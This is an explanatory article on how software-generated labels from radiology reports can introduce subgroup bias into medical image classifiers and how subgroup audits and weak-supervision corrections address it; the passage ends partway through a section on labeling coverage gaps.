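# Subgroup bias from machine-made labels in medical AI, and how subgroup audits detect it

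## How software makes the labels that medical models learn from

Subgroup bias in medical AI means that a model makes more errors, or different errors, for some groups of patients than for others, with groups defined by a recorded attribute such as sex, age, race or type of insurance. One possible cause is the training labels. A model that detects disease in medical images learns from images paired with labels that name the diseases present. In most large collections, a computer program produced those labels, usually by processing a doctor's report on the image. If the program errs more often for one group, the model can learn the error while its accuracy over all patients stays high. Researchers look for such failures with a subgroup audit, in which they measure the model's errors separately for each group and test whether the differences are real.

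Most of the evidence concerns chest X-rays. They are the most common imaging examination in the world, and hospitals store them with written reports from which software can extract labels.

### Why experts do not label the images

Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current image classifiers, needs tens of thousands to millions of labeled examples to perform at its best, according to *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017). Companies pay crowds of untrained workers to label ordinary photographs. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, ruled this out for X-rays because people without medical training cannot name the diseases in them.

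Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in interpreting medical images, can label them, but they are few and their time is expensive. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, noted that Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015. Even well-staffed hospitals cannot label everything. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) at Stanford released 224,316 chest X-rays in *CheXpert*, but their radiologists annotated only 200 studies for validation and 500 for testing (a study is one examination, which may include several images). Eight radiologists each read all 500 test studies, which took 4,000 readings in total.

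Developers usually deal with the shortage through weak supervision, which means training the model on labels from cheap, imperfect sources instead of expert labels. A source may be a set of rules, a database, another model or a program that processes medical reports. The result is a pseudolabel, a label that software assigns to a case and developers treat as true during training.

### From one X-ray to one label

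Irvin and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a report from their collection, which a radiologist wrote about a patient's chest X-ray. The radiologist described the outline of the heart and central chest as unremarkable and wrote that a diffuse pattern in the lungs could come from an atypical infection or from chronic scarring. The radiologist saw no consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), no pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and no pneumothorax (air around the lung), and noted old rib fractures.

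The text then passes through a report labeler, software that takes in a radiology report and outputs disease labels for the image. The CheXpert labeler, which the Stanford group wrote for this purpose, works in three stages:

1. It searches the report's Impression section, the radiologist's summary, for phrases that match 14 observations. Radiologists compiled the list of phrases by hand.
2. It applies grammatical rules to classify each mention as negative or uncertain. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
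3. It merges the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, a negative mention makes it negative. An observation that the radiologist did not mention stays blank.

For this patient, the output was positive for lung opacity and fracture, uncertain for pneumonia, and negative for an enlarged central chest, consolidation, pneumothorax and pleural effusion. The other seven observations were blank.

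The labeler checks for uncertainty before negation, because a rule for the word "exclude" would otherwise mark "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative. It marks a mentioned finding as positive by default, so when its rules miss a denial, it records the disease as present. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that the CheXpert labeler marked positive for pneumonia, although the radiologist had found nothing to suggest it.

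The labeler often leaves an observation blank because the report doesn't mention it. Johnson and colleagues ran the labeler on reports from a Boston hospital and counted 45,088 studies positive for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and 937 explicitly negative. In about three quarters of the studies, the radiologist had not mentioned atelectasis. Pneumothorax had 42,335 explicit negatives, because radiologists routinely rule it out in writing. Training needs a definite label, so developers often treat blanks as negatives. In CheXpert's published training counts, the positives, uncertains and negatives add up to the same 187,641 studies for every observation, which means that unmentioned observations were counted as negatives.

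The labeler outputs "No Finding", one of the 14 labels, when it has classified no disease as positive or uncertain, so missing a single phrase can make it label a sick patient as healthy. A radiologist checked 687 of the Boston reports by hand for Johnson and colleagues and considered 30 of them free of findings. The labeler gave 87% of those 30 the "No Finding" label, but only 38% of all the reports it gave that label were free of findings by the radiologist's reading. The 38% would be higher among ordinary reports, because the sample deliberately over-represented disease.

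The last step pairs each image with its labels and leaves out the report. The classifier, typically a neural network, takes only the image and outputs a probability for each finding. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities are close to the labels, whether or not the labels are correct.

Errors can also enter through the report itself, because the radiologist writes it for a clinical purpose, with the patient's history at hand, and leaves things out. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge without the reports, and then label the reports without the X-rays. Of the 794 findings they marked positive on the images, 59% were negative in the reports. Of the 618 they marked positive in the reports, 40% were negative on the images. Because the radiologists did all of this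 labeling, even perfect labeling software would not have removed these disagreements.

### Three public datasets

Three collections supply most of the training data and most of the audit evidence.

| Dataset | Hospital | Images | Patients | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 | Text-mining tools plus rules for negation and uncertainty |
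| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 | 65,240 | CheXpert labeler; radiologists for 700 validation and test studies |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 377,110 | 65,379 | CheXpert labeler and a second rule-based tool, NegBio |

ChestX-ray14 expands the ChestX-ray8 collection that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2017. Their software searched radiology reports for disease terms and discarded mentions that were negated or uncertain. The labels therefore mark each of the 14 diseases only as present or absent, and 60,412 images have none marked present. The same software labeled the test images. Irvin and colleagues called ChestX-ray14 problematic as a benchmark for that reason, and built the radiologist-labeled test set for CheXpert partly in response.

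MIMIC-CXR uses the same 14 observations as CheXpert. Johnson and colleagues published the cases on which its two labeling tools disagreed, which made up at most 2.6% of studies for any finding. This agreement is limited evidence that the labels are correct, because both tools searched for the same list of phrases and missed any wording not on it.

### Counting a classifier's errors

Suppose that a classifier processes the X-rays of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, and gives each patient a score between 0 and 1. The developers choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which the output counts as positive. With a threshold of 0.5 the invented counts might be these:

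| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags pneumonia | 80 | 90 |
| Model does not flag pneumonia | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Overall accuracy is 89%, but a model that flagged nobody would reach 90%. Lowering the threshold might raise sensitivity to 90% and the false positive rate to 20% without any change to the model itself.

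AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the sick patient has the higher score in 81,000 of them. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

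Fytas and colleagues prefer AUROC for comparing sets of labels because a change in the number of positive cases does not by itself change it. Rafferty and Rajan object that AUROC hides what happens at the threshold a hospital uses, where a missed pneumonia and a false alarm have very different consequences. Both points are valid. AUROC and threshold-based measures also both depend on a reference label for whether each patient has pneumonia, and in many studies that label comes from a report labeler too.

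### Combining several sources without true labels

The public datasets mostly use one labeler at a time. Developers in other settings often have several weak sources that overlap and conflict, and no expert labels to show which are reliable. Ratner and colleagues built Snorkel, a software system from Stanford, for this situation.

The user writes labeling functions, which are rules or programs that each vote on a case's label or abstain. For a lung X-ray, one function might search the report for a phrase, and another might look up the subject codes that a cataloguer attached to the report. Some cases get no votes. A label model then estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions' votes match.

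It may seem odd that agreement alone could reveal accuracy, but a small invented example shows how. Three functions, A, B and C, vote positive or negative on thousands of reports, and nobody knows the right answers. A and B agree on 74% of the reports, A and C on 66%, B and C on 62%. Assume that the functions do better than chance, that each is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, and that their mistakes are independent of one another. Rescale each accuracy so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1 (twice the accuracy, minus one), and rescale the agreement rates in the same way, to 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each rescaled agreement rate then equals the product of the two rescaled accuracies. For A this gives

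a² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64,

so a = 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same sum gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

Snorkel reaches its estimates by fitting a probability model to the whole table of votes, with the true label as a hidden variable. Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, give the standard form:

P(λ₁, …, λₘ, y) = (1/Z) exp(θ_y·y + Σⱼ θⱼ·λⱼ·y)

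Here y is the unknown true label (+1 or −1), λⱼ is the vote of function j, θ_y sets how common positive cases are, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight θⱼ is zero for a function that guesses at random, and it increases with the function's accuracy. The fitted model converts any set of votes into a probability. If A votes positive while B and C vote negative, and the disease is present in half of all cases, the odds of a positive label are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96, which is a probability of 49%. A majority vote would label this case negative, but the weighted pseudolabel keeps the 49% probability for training.

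Ratner and colleagues wrote 18 labeling functions, applied them to 3,851 lung X-ray reports, and used the output to train an image classifier. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 when trained on an unweighted average of the functions' votes and 0.76 when trained on hand labels. Weak supervision thus closed more than half of the gap between the unweighted average and hand labels, with a fraction of the effort.

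The method can misjudge how accurate the labeling functions are when its assumptions are wrong. Ratner and colleagues describe ten functions, of which five are exact copies of one another and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the copies are always right and the good functions are right half the time. Snorkel therefore also tries to detect which functions are correlated. The standard model also assumes that each function is equally accurate on all cases, but Shin and colleagues point out that a function can be far more accurate for one group of people than for another.

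### Labels that a model makes for itself

In semi-supervised learning, the word "pseudolabel" also refers to labels that a model predicts for its own training. In self-training, developers train a model on the labeled cases, use it to predict labels for the rest, and train again on both. Unlike weak supervision, which draws on outside information such as a radiologist's words, this process bases the new labels only on what the model has already learned. The model can therefore mislabel cases it has not learned to recognize and then train on those errors.

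Irvin and colleagues tried self-training on CheXpert's uncertain labels. They trained a model without the uncertain cases, replaced each uncertain label with the model's predicted probability, and continued training. This gave an AUROC of 0.939 for consolidation, compared with 0.938 when they left the uncertain cases out. Simpler fixes made a larger difference for some findings. For atelectasis, counting every uncertain case as positive gave 0.858 and counting every one as negative gave 0.811, probably because radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually mean it is present. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) uses a variant of self-training called noisy student training to add images from three further datasets to the labeled MIMIC-CXR cases.

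### From rules to language models

The labelers behind the three datasets rely on hand-written rules. CheXbert, from 2020, instead uses BERT, a small language model, trained on the output of a rule-based labeler and on expert annotations. In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of labeler on 685 MIMIC-CXR reports that people had labeled. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the software's positive labels that are correct. For findings that were present, the CheXpert labeler scored 83.6 out of 100, NegBio 84.4 and CheXbert 88.1. Yu and colleagues' own language model, small enough to run inside a hospital, scored 84.2 on the same reports, but on 200 reports from the NIH it scored 84.6 and CheXbert 82.6.

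Uncertain findings are still the hardest for the closely examined systems to label. CheXbert's score for separating present, absent and uncertain findings fell from 94.8 on the MIMIC-CXR reports to 56.9 on the NIH reports. Part of the drop comes from the annotation scheme, which also counted phrases such as "unchanged" as uncertain.

Better labelers produce better classifiers. In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on the same CheXpert images with labels from different labelers, then tested each version against radiologists' labels. The best labeler, VisualCheXbert, had an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.55 for the next best. The classifiers trained on their labels reached AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.83, respectively.

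In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly used large language models to label reports. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a large model labels reports and a BERT-type model then learns from those labels. Its labels cover 76 kinds of abnormality instead of the usual 13 or 14. *Med-AR* (2026) compared seven large models and chose Gemini 3 Flash to relabel MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. It had no expert labels to check against, and the paper describes the result as weak supervision, since models that agree can make the same mistake.

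In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026), GPT-5.4 relabeled 24,434 chest CT reports and matched the dataset's existing labels 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed a sample of 97 disagreements and supported GPT-5.4 in 72. This is good evidence that language models can correct older labels, though reviewing disagreements cannot reveal errors that both sets of labels share.

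The new tools also repeat some old design choices. The prompt in *GreenRFM* (2026) tells the language model to output −1 both when a report is ambiguous and when it lacks information, which merges two of the CheXpert labeler's four outputs. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), a study of arm and hand X-rays, found that its language model caught only some of the uncertain cases that people had marked. Labelers are now also trained on the output of earlier labelers. Yu and colleagues trained their model mainly on the output of CheXbert, which had itself learned partly from hand-written rules, and they warn that their model inherits CheXbert's errors and biases.

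## Label errors that differ between patient groups

Whether label errors affect some patient groups more than others depends on which patients get the wrong labels, and on whether the errors make sick patients look healthy or healthy patients look sick. A dataset with few wrong labels can therefore put one group at a serious disadvantage, while one with many may affect all groups alike.

### Random errors, class-dependent errors and label bias

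Label noise is any mismatch between the recorded label and the patient's true condition. Noise is random when every label has the same chance of being wrong, such as when a clerk mistypes one entry in twenty. Noise is class-dependent when that chance varies with the true condition. A labeler might miss 20% of pneumonias but wrongly report pneumonia in only 2% of healthy patients. Label bias means the rate or direction of error differs between groups, among patients with the same true condition. If a labeler misses 10% of pneumonias in men and 25% in women, its labels are biased against women.

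Random errors can look class-dependent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and each patient's label has a 5% chance of being flipped. On average, five sick patients get a negative label and 45 healthy patients get a positive one. The dataset then has 140 positive labels, of which 45 (32%) are wrong, and 860 negative labels, of which 5 (0.6%) are wrong. A reviewer who checked only positive labels would conclude that the labeler exaggerates disease, although the error rate is the same for sick and healthy patients. To avoid this mistake, the reviewer has to count errors separately among patients who truly have the disease and those who don't.

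Class-dependent errors can look like label bias. If a labeler misses 20% of pneumonias in every group and produces no false positives, 6% of the labels are wrong in a group where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and 2% are wrong in a group where 10% have it. The error rate is three times as high in the sicker group, but the labeler is equally likely to miss a pneumonia in either group. The difference comes from how common the disease is, so it is not label bias by the definition above. This matters for the evidence on age, because older patients have more disease.

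Label errors are hardest to classify when they are random within each group but occur at different rates, say 5% of labels for patients under 40 and 15% for those over 80. The definition above counts these errors as label bias. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) classifies them as random noise and uses "label bias" only for errors that are systematic within a group, such as regular underdiagnosis. The paper makes this distinction because a model can still learn the correct boundary between sick and healthy patients from randomly flipped labels, though it needs more data, whereas systematic errors shift the boundary.

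### Where the error enters

A disease becomes a positive label only if the radiologist sees it on the image, the report mentions it and the labeler extracts it from the text. Each step can fail more often for some patients than for others.

Radiologists do not perform equally well on all patients. In *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026), three human experts classified chest X-rays without software help. Their accuracy, averaged over 26 disease categories, differed by 11.8, 12.6 and 14.4 percentage points between the best and worst of four age groups, and by less than 1.6 points between men and women. Accuracy was measured against the dataset's own labels, so if those are less reliable for older patients, label errors account for part of the age gap.

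Petersen and colleagues give other reasons why diagnoses may be less accurate for one group. Breast tissue covers part of the chest in frontal X-rays, which makes women's images harder to interpret. Doctors underdiagnose coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disease of the heart's small vessels that probably affects mainly women. Studies have also found racial bias in how doctors assess pain. A label can mislead even when the record behind it is accurate. Petersen and colleagues cite a commercial program that learned to predict patients' need for care from their past healthcare costs. Because access to care differed between racial groups, low costs did not always mean low need, and the program's predictions were severely biased.

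Radiology reports can omit findings that are visible in the image, as Fytas and colleagues found, and the results of Jain and colleagues suggest the same. Radiologists who examined the images of CheXpert's 500 test studies marked an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and central chest) in 253 of them. Against those labels, the rule-based CheXpert labeler had an F1 of at most 0.20, and CheXbert, which is better at processing report text, reached 0.23. Since better text processing hardly helped, most of the reports probably did not mention the finding. Jain and colleagues did not compare patient groups, so their results do not show whether radiologists omit more findings for some patients than for others.

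The labeler can also misread a report that is correct, as it did with the denied pneumonias described earlier.

These losses compound. Suppose 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B have a disease. The reports record it for 90% of the patients in group A and 80% in group B, and the labeler detects 95% of the recorded cases in group A and 90% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
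| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Report records the disease | 900 | 800 |
| Labeler also marks it positive | 855 | 720 |
| Share of sick patients with a positive label | 85.5% | 72% |
| Sick patients labeled healthy | 145 | 280 |

Sick patients in group B are almost twice as likely as those in group A to get a healthy label. A developer who tested the labeler only against the reports would find 95% for group A and 90% for group B, a gap of 5 points instead of 13.5. Raising the labeler's performance in group B to 95% would increase the share of that group's sick patients who are labeled correctly to 76%, leaving a gap of 9.5 points. Raising the completeness of group B's reports to 90%, with no change to the labeler, would increase that share to 81% and leave a gap of 4.5 points. In this example, even a perfect labeler would leave a gap of 10 points, because most of the difference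 comes from the reports.

### Radiologists' checks of public labels

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists whether they agreed with the labels of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images from each of six categories in each dataset. One radiologist agreed with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59%, and each agreed with about half of the CheXpert labels. Agreement was highest for "No Finding", at 75% to 85%. For pneumonia in CheXpert, it was 35% for one radiologist and 15% for the other.

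Agreement was also low for lung cancer, between 15% and 40%. Neither dataset has a lung cancer label, so Rafferty and Rajan used the "Lung Lesion" label instead, on a radiologist's advice. Not all lesions are cancer, so some of the disagreement may come from this substitution.

Rafferty and Rajan then compared the disputed labels with the original reports to find the source of the errors. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist had rejected the labels of 70 images. The report supported the radiologist in 64 cases, the label in five and neither in one. In MIMIC-CXR, the report supported the radiologist in 61 of 71 cases, although the published counts for that dataset add up to 74. They conclude that the labeler's misreading of context and negation is a major source of error.

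This result doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that reports often omit findings, because the two kinds of study can detect different errors. Five of Rafferty and Rajan's six categories contain only images with a positive label, and a labeler that treats every mention as positive by default makes most of its mistakes on such images. For rare diseases, a sample of positive labels contains many errors even if the labeler seldom makes one, as the random-flip example showed. Disease that the reports omit appears mainly among the 20 images labeled "No Finding", and the radiologists rejected three to five of those in each dataset.

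The radiologists also disagreed with each other about roughly one image in five. In most of those cases, one saw the disease while the other saw nothing abnormal or could not tell whether it was there. Expert labels are thus a better reference than machine-made ones, but they also contain errors.

In *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen reports that the CheXpert labeler and a negation tool had processed, and corrected the labels. The software gave "No Finding" to 99% of the reports that the radiologists considered clear, but 30% of its "No Finding" labels were wrong. The true share of wrong labels may be somewhat higher, because reviewers who correct existing labels tend to let doubtful ones stand.

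### Error rates by age, sex and race

These checks measure how common label errors are, but not whether they are more common in some patient groups. Santomartino and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools*. They compared four labeling tools with three radiologists' annotations of chest X-ray reports for 14 disease labels. One set of reports came from 692 MIMIC-CXR patients, chosen to balance the numbers across age, sex, and racial and ethnic groups. The other was a complete collection from Indiana University with 3,665 patients.

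| Tool | Method | Accuracy, Indiana | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | Labels scored, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert labeler | Rules | 92.6% | 90.2% | 9,688 |
| RadReportAnnotator | Deep learning | 82.9% | 92.2% | 3,114 |
| GPT-4 | Large language model | 94.3% | 91.6% | 7,336 |
| cTAKES | Rules and machine learning | 84.7% | 88.7% | 9,688 |

The accuracies look high partly because most patients have only a few of the 14 findings, so a tool that always answered "negative" would also be right most of the time. The ranking is also less clear than it seems, because RadReportAnnotator's score covers only a third of the 9,688 labels (692 reports × 14 findings) and GPT-4's covers about three quarters.

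Error rates differed significantly between age groups for every tool in both datasets, except for RadReportAnnotator on MIMIC-CXR. CheXpert, RadReportAnnotator and cTAKES had their highest error rates in patients over 80, with a mean of 15.8% (standard deviation 5.0). GPT-4 had its highest rate, 8.3%, in patients aged 60 to 80. The researchers also balanced their MIMIC-CXR sample by sex, race and ethnicity, but the abstract gives subgroup results only for age. The study is therefore good evidence that error rates differ by age, but weak evidence that they are similar for men and women or across racial groups.

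The radiology news article *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* (AuntMinnie) quotes the research group's view that biased labelers may explain biases in image models trained on their labels. The group recommends more diverse and more recent training data to reduce the bias, but the CheXpert labeler follows hand-written rules and would need new rules instead.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence on sex and ethnicity in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They selected 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert labeler had marked "No Finding", with about 200 from each combination of sex and ethnicity (White, Black or other). A radiologist checked the text of each report without seeing the image or any information about the patient. Only 64.1% of the labels were correct. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or any combination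 of the two, but it did differ by age. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

With roughly 400 reports per ethnic group, the study could easily miss a difference of less than about seven percentage points. It also covers only one label and one direction of error, sick patients labeled healthy. Still, the results make it unlikely that the CheXpert labeler handles "No Finding" very differently across ethnic groups.

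The age result is harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues measured the share of "No Finding" labels that were correct, and this share depends on how many patients are healthy. Suppose that a labeler gives "No Finding" to 90% of clear reports and 20% of all others, whatever the patient's age. If 600 of 1,000 young patients have clear reports, the labeler outputs 540 correct and 80 wrong "No Finding" labels, so 87% are correct. If only 200 of 1,000 old patients have clear reports, it outputs 180 correct and 160 wrong ones, so 53% are correct. The "No Finding" label is therefore far less reliable for old patients, even though the labeler has the same error rates for both ages.

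Something like this probably explains part of the gap. In MIMIC-CXR, 63% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 are labeled "No Finding", compared with 23% from patients over 80.

Differences in disease could also explain some of Santomartino and colleagues' age effect, since their error rates combine all 14 labels and patients with more findings give a labeler more chances to make mistakes. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the tools processed reports from the same patients and GPT-4's errors peaked in a younger age group than the other tools' errors did. The finding that older patients get more wrong labels is well established, but it is still unclear how much of this is label bias in the strict sense. A study could settle this by reporting each tool's errors separately for patients with and without each disease.

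The disagreement over definitions also affects this result. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as label bias, while Petersen and colleagues cite it as an example of mainly random noise. The data cannot show which description is right, because the radiologist checked only "No Finding" labels and so could not count errors in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues add that older patients often have several diseases at once, which makes their reports harder for both software and radiologists to label.

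### Do language-model labelers treat groups equally?

Language models have made labelers more accurate overall. In *CLEAR* (2025), a language-model labeler beat both CheXbert and the CheXpert labeler on every accuracy measure against expert labels, with clear gains on rare findings such as fracture. Yamagishi found that an older set of CT labels was especially unreliable for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). Radiologists agreed with GPT-5.4 rather than the existing label in 91 of 99 disputed cases.

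Such gains on single findings can benefit some groups more than others. Zhang and colleagues report that in MIMIC-CXR, the CheXpert labeler marked a fracture on 2.25% of images from patients over 80, compared with 1.02% for patients aged 18 to 40, and on 1.98% of images from White patients, compared with 0.74% for Black patients. A labeler that often misses fractures would therefore mislabel a larger share of images from older and White patients, even if it missed the same share of fractures in every group. A labeler that is better at fractures would reduce this difference.

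Few tests report results by group, and those that do are small. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* (2025) evaluated GPT-4o on the report summaries of 200 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung. The F1 was 0.970 for women and 0.972 for men. It was at least 0.963 in every age group up to 90 and 0.823 for patients aged 90 and over. Only ten patients were that old, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1, so the drop could be due to chance. The study reports no comparison by race.

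In October 2026, *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* compared language models of several sizes that extracted symptoms from clinical notes. The largest model (70 billion parameters) had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women and performed consistently across racial groups. A model with 3 billion parameters varied more, with an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. The researchers consider these comparisons exploratory, and their second test set included one Asian patient and two Black patients.

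The difference between large and small models, if larger tests confirm it, would matter to hospitals that want to keep patient reports on their own computers, because small models are the easiest to run locally. Yu and colleagues built their labeler from models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to make it easier to run locally. They note that MAPLEZ, a labeler based on a 70-billion-parameter model, needs about 150 gigabytes of graphics memory.

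### A model of sources that work better for one group

Shin and colleagues studied label bias that can also arise when developers combine several labeling functions. In their example, a bank uses a credit score to label loan applicants as good or bad risks. Recent immigrants have had little time to build a credit history, so a score threshold that works for other applicants may be highly inaccurate for them.

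Shin and colleagues replace the fixed weight that each function has in the standard label model with one that shrinks with distance:

P(λ₁, …, λₘ, y) = (1/Z) exp(θ_y·y + Σⱼ [θⱼ / (1 + d(cⱼ, x))]·λⱼ·y)

Compared with the standard model, the new element is cⱼ, the center of function j, meaning the kind of case on which it is most accurate. The term d(cⱼ, x) measures how far the case x lies from that center. If the two classes are equally common, a function's accuracy on a case at distance d is

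1 / (1 + exp(−2θ / (1 + d))).

With θ = 1.1, the function is right 90% of the time at its center, 75% at distance 1, 61% at distance 4 and 55% at distance 10.

In the model, the groups differ because some process has shifted one group's features. Each person has underlying characteristics that determine the true label, and a transformation converts these into the features that the labeling functions use. The transformation changes nothing for one group but moves people in the other away from a function's center, as a short credit history does to an applicant who would repay. Shin and colleagues checked this on Adult, a dataset of US incomes, using labeling functions they wrote themselves. Accuracy fell with distance from the center, and the group with lower accuracy was further away. One function was right 90% to 100% of the time in one group and 60% to 70% in the other.

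The paper proves that, in this model, a function's accuracy for a group approaches 50%, the same as guessing, as the transformation moves that group further and further from the function's center. Its accuracy for the other group does not change. The true labels do not depend on the transformation, so machine-made labels can be unfair even for a dataset on which a model trained with true labels would be perfectly fair.

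The theorem describes a worst case and does not show how far apart real patient groups are. Its condition, as stated, is also slightly too weak. It requires only that the group's average distance from the center grow without limit, which would also happen if half the group moved away and the other half stayed. The function would then remain accurate for the half that stayed. The conclusion does hold when the whole group moves, as in Shin and colleagues' example.

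Their correction, source bias mitigation, tries to undo the shift before the votes enter the label model:

1. For each labeling function, estimate the accuracy in each group separately, using only the agreement between functions, as in the three-function example earlier.
2. If the accuracies differ by more than a set threshold, map the cases of the less accurate group onto the more accurate group. The mapping uses optimal transport, a method that finds the cheapest way to rearrange one cloud of points into the shape of another.
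3. Give each mapped case the vote that the function cast on its nearest neighbor in the more accurate group.
4. Combine the corrected votes and train the model as usual.

The method doesn't require true labels, but it does require the group each case belongs to. Shin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the remaining gap in accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of cases in the smaller group, so halving the gap takes about four times as many cases from that group. The correction is therefore least reliable for small groups.

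They tested three versions: one skips the transport and copies the nearest neighbor's vote, one uses a linear mapping, and one uses a more flexible method called Sinkhorn. On Adult, the model predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, and the groups were men and women. On Bank Marketing, it predicted whether a customer would open a deposit account, and the groups were customers under 25 and all others. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups in the share of people for whom the model predicts a positive label.

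| Training labels | Adult: accuracy | Adult: F1 | Adult: gap | Bank: accuracy | Bank: F1 | Bank: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.824 | 0.564 | 0.216 | 0.912 | 0.518 | 0.128 |
| Weak supervision, uncorrected | 0.717 | 0.587 | 0.475 | 0.674 | 0.258 | 0.543 |
| Nearest neighbor only | 0.720 | 0.592 | 0.439 | 0.876 | 0.550 | 0.106 |
| Linear transport | 0.560 | 0.472 | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.304 | 0.095 |
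| Sinkhorn transport | 0.723 | 0.590 | 0.429 | 0.847 | 0.515 | 0.122 |
| Linear transport, sentence encoding | 0.700 | 0.520 | 0.015 | 0.892 | 0.305 | 0.104 |
| Sinkhorn transport, sentence encoding | 0.782 | 0.448 | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.080 | 0.109 |

The paper's headline figures, a 32% improvement in accuracy and an 82.5% reduction in the gap, both come from linear transport on Bank Marketing. On Adult, the same version lowered accuracy from 0.717 to 0.560, nearly doubled the gap, and raised the difference in sensitivity between men and women from 0.325 to 0.980. Shin and colleagues suspect the cause is that the dataset stores categories such as occupation as columns of zeros and ones, which can distort distances between people.

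They therefore converted each row into a short English description, encoded it with the language model BERT, and ran the correction on the encodings. This almost eliminated the gap on Adult, but F1 fell from 0.587 without correction to 0.520 with linear transport and 0.448 with Sinkhorn. On Bank Marketing, Sinkhorn transport with sentence encoding had an F1 of only 0.080, so the model was nearly useless for finding the customers who would open an account. The simplest version, which only copies the nearest neighbor's vote, was the safest choice because it raised accuracy and F1 and narrowed the gap on both datasets, though only slightly on Adult.

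None of these experiments was medical. The four other datasets contain online comments and photographs of faces, and results on them were also mixed. For toxic online comments, the gap fell from 0.560 to as little as 0.028, but F1 also fell, from 0.223 to 0.047. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot predict how fair the result will be.

The correction assumes that a case and its nearest neighbor in the other group have the same true label, so it tends to make the groups' labels alike even where the groups really differ. On Adult, the version with a gap of zero predicted high incomes for equal shares of men and women, although 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data had them. This would be a further problem in medicine, because disease also differs between groups, especially between the young and the old. If developers gave 85-year-olds the labels of similar-looking 40-year-olds,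 they could remove real disease from the training data along with the labeler's errors.

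## Patients whom the labeling sources miss

A labeling source can also fail patients by giving them no label. Coverage is the share of a subgroup's cases that receive a label from at least one source, while accuracy is the share of the assigned labels that are correct. Suppose a labeling function looks up each patient's diagnosis codes and abstains when the record contains none. Its labels are correct 95% of the time for both insured and uninsured patients. If 80% of insured patients and 40% of uninsured patients have coded records, the function covers insured patients at twice the rate.

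A developer who checks only the labels the function assigned will miss this difference. Shin and colleagues' label model cannot represent it either, because every source in their model votes on every case.

### Dropping unlabeled cases or counting them as negative

When the labeling sources miss a patient, developers must either leave that patient out of training or assign a default label, usually negative. In an invented dataset, the sources cover 90% of group A and 50% of group B. Every label the sources assign is correct, 20% of each group is sick, and coverage does not depend on whether a patient is sick.

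| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a label | 8,100 | 500 |
| Sick patients | 1,800 | 200 |
| Sick patients with a positive label | 1,620 | 100 |
| Share of the training set if developers drop unlabeled cases | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Share of patients labeled sick if developers count unlabeled cases as negative | 18% | 10% |

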